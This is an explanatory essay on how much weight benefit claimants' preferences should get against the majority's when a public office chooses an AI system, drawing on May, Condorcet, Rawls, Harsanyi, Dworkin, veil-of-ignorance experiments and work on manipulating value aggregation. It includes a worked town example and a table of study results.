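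The Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to pick out Universal Credit claims for fraud checks. In December 2024, *The Guardian* published findings from an internal assessment obtained by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. It found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but had not examined race or sex. The department replied that a member of staff always makes the final decision. Parliament has since passed the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, which lets the department require banks to flag claimants' accounts that appear to break the eligibility rules. Claimants can appeal if staff then stop their benefit, but they cannot appeal the check itself.

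## When should a smaller group's preferences outweigh the majority's?

The law may require an agency to consult claimants without specifying how much weight their preferences should get relative to everyone else's. In the survey example, claimants rated the faster program 47 on average and non-claimants rated it 52.9. With a cut-off of 50, the office would buy the program if it gave each person's rating equal weight. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be unfair.

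### The case for counting everyone equally

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, in a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Anyone who wants a different rule has to explain why some people should count for more. An elected government also answers to all adults, and the majority could reasonably object if the government discounted their views.

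In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet argued that majorities tend to be right when each voter is more likely than not to be right. If 81 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of picking the better option, the majority picks it about 82% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, that falls to about 18%. Non-claimants who misjudge what claimants want could have a less than even chance of picking the option that would serve claimants.

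Taxpayers also fund the system, and it is plausible that those who pay for a service should have a say in what it costs. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill went further, arguing that only people who paid taxes should elect the assembly that set them, and that anyone receiving poor relief should lose the vote. Britain kept a disqualification of that kind until 1918, though few people would defend it now. Claimants pay taxes too, and taxpayers already help to decide how generous benefits are when they elect a government. Once the law entitles someone to a benefit, wrongly refusing it only saves money that the majority has agreed to spend.

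The program might increase total welfare even if only claimants' welfare counts. Suppose 1,000 eligible people apply. Public servants wrongly refuse 300 of them, while a program that answers three weeks sooner wrongly refuses 322. The 678 people it approves wait 2,034 fewer weeks in total, or about 92 weeks for each of the 22 extra refusals. Someone who is refused but wins an appeal after six months loses only 26 weeks. Adding up the weeks therefore favours the program, unless many of the people it refuses never appeal.

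### Weight in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to what they have at stake in it. On this view, equal votes suit only decisions that affect everyone about equally. In the town, the office would keep its public servants if each claimant had more than 3.9 times as much at stake as each non-claimant. A 5% chance of applying this year gives a non-claimant a twentieth of a claimant's stake, and his share of any tax saving is unlikely to raise that to the roughly one quarter needed for the office to buy the program.

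Stakes are hard to measure. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, compares weighting people by the strength of their preferences to voting with money, and warns that the wealthy may pay a lot for something they hardly care about. The company selling the program could have more money at stake than all twenty claimants together. The office would therefore have to measure stakes by the effect on people's lives, which requires judgement.

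Baum also describes a dispute about who should have a say. One principle includes everyone subject to a decision, and another includes everyone the decision affects. Only claimants are subject to the program's decisions. The wider principle includes taxpayers, but it also includes claimants' children, whom the survey of 100 adults omits.

### Priority for the worst off

The philosopher John Rawls argued that everyone should have equal basic liberties, and that economic inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*). He thought people would agree to this behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would instead choose whatever gave the best average result.

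The chatbot reply raises each non-claimant's welfare by 1 unit and lowers each claimant's by 3. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 adults would expect to gain 0.2 units, so the office would accept the reply under Harsanyi's rule and reject it under Rawls's. If each claimant lost 10 units, the office would reject it under both. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* describes a position in between, from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which the weight of people's interests depends on where they rank in the distribution. Counting claimants' losses just over a third more than non-claimants' gains would be enough to reject the reply that lowers claimants' welfare by 3 units. The office could therefore give claimants some priority without accepting the drawbacks of a strict max-min rule.

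Giving priority to the worst off also casts doubt on the calculation about waiting. Ninety-two people may manage if they each wait another week, whereas one person who goes six months without money could lose her home. But public servants leave people in that position too. If the office compared only the worst outcome under each option, the options would tie, so it would still need to consider how many people each one leaves in that position.

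Rawls's theory provides only limited support for following claimants' preferences. He ranked people by prospects such as income and opportunities, not by how far they get what they want. Under his principle, the office should improve the position of the worst off, which is a reason to follow their preferences only if they are the best judges of what would improve it. He also meant the principle for society's basic institutions. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports a disagreement over whether these include private companies, so the principle applies more clearly to the benefits system than to the firm that supplies the chatbot.

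### Majority tyranny and rights

In *Democracy in America* (1835), Alexis de Tocqueville asked where a wronged American could turn for help when the majority formed public opinion, elected the legislature and sat on the juries. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), added that social pressure could be as oppressive as law. Tocqueville hoped that courts, local government and voluntary associations would restrain the majority. Mill wanted proportional representation, which would give the town's claimants a fifth of the seats, so they could make their case but would still lose the vote.

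*The violence of the majority* (Hendawy, 2025) applies the warning to AI systems that learn mainly from majority perspectives. Hendawy blames a "utilitarian logic" that optimises accuracy for the largest groups in the data. She describes the problem fairly, but counting correct answers is not utilitarian. A utilitarian would weigh each error by the harm it causes, such as a claimant's lost rent, whereas an accuracy score gives every error the same weight.

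Rights protect a minority differently, by setting limits that no majority may override. Robodebt would have violated claimants' rights even if 80% of Australians had supported it, because it demanded money without a legal basis. However, a right never to suffer a wrongful refusal would rule out using public servants as well as the program. A right to an explanation, a prompt hearing and back payment is more workable. It would apply to both options and leave the office free to choose between them.

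The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who described rights as "trumps" over the general welfare, argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that what people want for others shouldn't count alongside what they want for themselves, because counting both gives some people a double say. A non-claimant's view on how an office should treat a stranger's application is a preference about others, even if he means well, whereas his wish for lower taxes is about himself. Non-claimants in the welfare studies mostly gave views about others. If those were excluded, as Dworkin's argument implies, claimants would dominate the count without extra weight. But most political opinions concern other people, so excluding them all would leave little to vote on.

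Jeremy Waldron replies that people disagree about rights too, and that voting is a fair way to settle those disagreements. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he says that majority tyranny is a worry mainly when the people whose rights are at issue also lose the vote. The claimant studies suggest that this condition is only partly met, since many claimants would be on the winning side.

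### What people chose behind a veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested how people choose when they don't know their own position. They recruited 2,508 UK residents through Prolific and analysed the answers of 2,101 after excluding those who failed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, and was told that a bigger harvest would earn a bigger bonus. Some of the four fields had far more trees than others. The other three players were bots, but in every study except one the researchers told participants they were human.

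Each participant chose how an AI assistant would help with the harvest. It could "collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the dense fields, or collect them for the players who were "most disadvantaged at the start of the round". The researchers randomly assigned participants to choose before or after learning which field they had.

The table shows how choosing behind the veil affected the odds of picking the assistant that helped the disadvantaged.

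| Study | Recruited | What was distinctive | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger and preregistered | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played the game in real time | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

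An odds ratio of 2.6 raises a 50% chance to 72%. Weidinger and colleagues say that most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst off, and a chart in Gabriel and McKee (2023), *How can we build human values into AI?*, shows that almost three-quarters did. Gabriel and McKee, who both worked on the research, also write that the pattern appeared in all five versions, but the fifth study doesn't support that. Its analysis included only 196 people and could have missed a moderate effect. Even so, the wording may matter, since "most disadvantaged" evokes sympathy and "Principle A" doesn't.

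Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works by making people consider fairness. In the first study, mentioning fairness explained 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for politics. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices made on other grounds. Concern for other people also can't be the whole explanation, because the veil had an effect even when participants knew the others were bots.

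The researchers then assigned each participant a new field and asked what they would choose in a hypothetical second round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, and had benefited, would now lose by making the same choice. Of these, 66% repeated their choice if they had first made it behind the veil, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. But the veil may not have made anyone's views more stable. The people who had known their position had picked the option that they knew would help them, so many were probably following self-interest both times.

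These experiments suggest that some opposition to helping the worst off comes from people knowing they aren't among them. The experiments don't show that the worst off should come first, and Weidinger and colleagues accept that data can't settle a moral question. Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*, quotes the researchers as saying that how to choose values fairly and inclusively is still an open question.

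The experiments are also a poor model of the town. In the real-time version, the assistant mainly helped two of the four players whichever instruction it followed, so the disadvantaged weren't a minority. Participants also got their fields by chance, whereas many people think claimants are partly responsible for their situation. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021), a review of surveys and laboratory studies, found that people care a great deal about why incomes differ. It concludes that a majority won't necessarily support policies that give priority to the worse off.

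Veil-of-ignorance reasoning doesn't always favour the weaker party. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with over 6,000 people, in which this reasoning led people to choose the greatest total benefit, for example in a medical dilemma and a decision about self-driving cars. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, describes two later studies about who should get a scarce ventilator. The veil shifted people towards saving younger patients and reversed older participants' opposition to this.

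Behind a veil of ignorance, a non-claimant imagines that he might turn out to be a claimant. This can remove his self-interest, but he still has to guess what claimants want, and the welfare studies found that non-claimants guess badly.

### Preferences shaped by deprivation

Whether claimants' preferences should count for more depends partly on how well those preferences reflect their interests. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described how people's wishes can shrink to fit what is available without their noticing, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to want less. Amartya Sen's best-known example is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although Sen thought the widows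 were probably worse off. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, raises the same concern about AI systems that learn from preferences.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum lists things that everyone should be able to have or do, such as good health and some control over their surroundings. She argues that a government should guarantee a minimum of each, whether or not people ask for it. Critics object that such a list may replace poor people's judgement with a philosopher's. Nussbaum replies that people remain free not to use what the government guarantees.

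Adaptation should make people ask for too little, so it doesn't easily explain why claimants were warier of the program than everyone else. It might explain why they gave speed only half as much weight as non-claimants did. People who have repeatedly waited months may have stopped expecting anything better. If so, claimants' answers would understate how much they would benefit from faster payment, and the case for the program would be stronger than their preferences suggest. The office could compare first-time applicants with long-term claimants, or ask people again after they have received a quick decision. It should be just as suspicious of non-claimants' answers, since a taxpayer who has always been paid on time has also adapted to his circumstances.

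### Intolerant minorities

A vulnerable group can want to harm another. Suppose most of the town's claimants want the office to decide immigrants' claims last. Baum points out that a system designed to follow society's values will include objectionable views if anyone holds them, and giving claimants extra weight would give this view more influence.

The reasons for giving claimants extra weight also limit that weight. Claimants have a special say over the program because its errors harm them, but this rule would harm the immigrants in the queue, who have at least as much at stake. A right to equal treatment would exclude the rule no matter who proposed it. Baum suggests a hybrid of this kind, in which people's values guide a system only within limits set by a separate ethical standard. That standard can't come from the count of preferences it is supposed to limit, so someone has to choose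 and defend it.

### Who decides which groups are vulnerable?

Baum divides the design of such a system into three decisions: whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Each has several defensible answers, so a designer can pick the one that gives the result they want and then offer a respectable reason for it.

Suppose the office is paying 12 of the town's 20 claimants and has refused the other eight. The 12 rate the program 51 on average and the eight rate it 41, for an overall average of 47. If the managers survey only the people they pay, they can truthfully report that the claimants they asked support the program, but they will have left out the people who know most about refusals. They could get a similar result by asking about "faster payments" without mentioning errors. Baum also warns about tactics that affect who takes part, such as refusing employees time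 off to vote. Holding the office's only meeting during working hours would have much the same effect.

Baum's examples come mostly from elections, because few AI systems in use combine people's values. But gerrymandering and loaded questions are common enough in politics to make the comparison reasonable. Baum also considers some manipulation good. His definition is broad enough to include the campaign for women's suffrage, which he sees as good because it corrected women's exclusion from the vote.

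Groups also compete for protection. Low-paid taxpayers, pensioners and disabled claimants can all say that they stand to lose most, and the best organised group may get it. Li notes that participation puts the burden on groups to state their own values, so the result depends on whether they have the means to do it. The office has to choose a definition of "claimant", but it can make manipulation harder by publishing that definition before it sees any answers and reporting whether a different one would have changed the decision.

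### When protection becomes paternalism

Giving claimants' preferences more weight is different from overruling claimants for their own good. From 2016, Australia put 80% of some welfare recipients' payments on a Cashless Debit Card, which they couldn't use to buy alcohol, gamble or withdraw cash. The government presented the card as protection, but many people who had to use it found it humiliating, and Parliament voted to abolish it in 2022.

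A rule that claimants support can still be paternalistic towards those who disagree. If the office keeps its public servants because the average claimant prefers them, a claimant who needs money this week and would accept the extra risk of using the program has to wait. The office could instead let each applicant choose between the program and a public servant, so nobody would need to decide how much weight to give a group's preferences. This would cost more than a single system, and the choice would be real only if the office kept enough staff to keep the wait for a public servant from growing. Individual choice also wouldn't work for decisions that apply to everyone, such as whom to investigate for fraud.

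### Giving the losing side a reason to accept

Some people will lose whichever rule the office adopts. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) ask why those people should accept what an AI system does when reasonable people disagree about the moral question. The reason could be that the system is likely to be right, or that its behaviour follows from a legitimate political process. Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourced judgements, RLHF and constitutional AI provide neither reason. Paid raters aren't moral experts, and nobody elected them or the company that wrote the principles.

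The argument is just as much a problem for people who want to protect minorities. An engineer who decides to count each claimant four times has no more authority than one who counts everybody once, and the town's 80 non-claimants could fairly question the engineer's right to decide. Even with a good reason for the weighting, they still have a fair objection if they had no say in it and can't challenge it.

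LaCroix therefore argues that alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering. Institutions must decide what a system may optimise, who can inspect it and whose interests prevail when they conflict. He doubts that a fair procedure is enough, because people with more power and expertise will influence it more, and because the system may still not do what everyone agreed it should. In Amsterdam, for example, claimants lost despite having a formal procedure.

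A governance process doesn't determine the right weight either. The office buys the program if each claimant counts twice as much as each non-claimant, but not if each counts four times as much. The town's elected council could hear from claimants, vote on a weight, publish its reasons and set a date to reconsider. Either group could then campaign to change the weight, which they couldn't do if it existed only in a supplier's training code.
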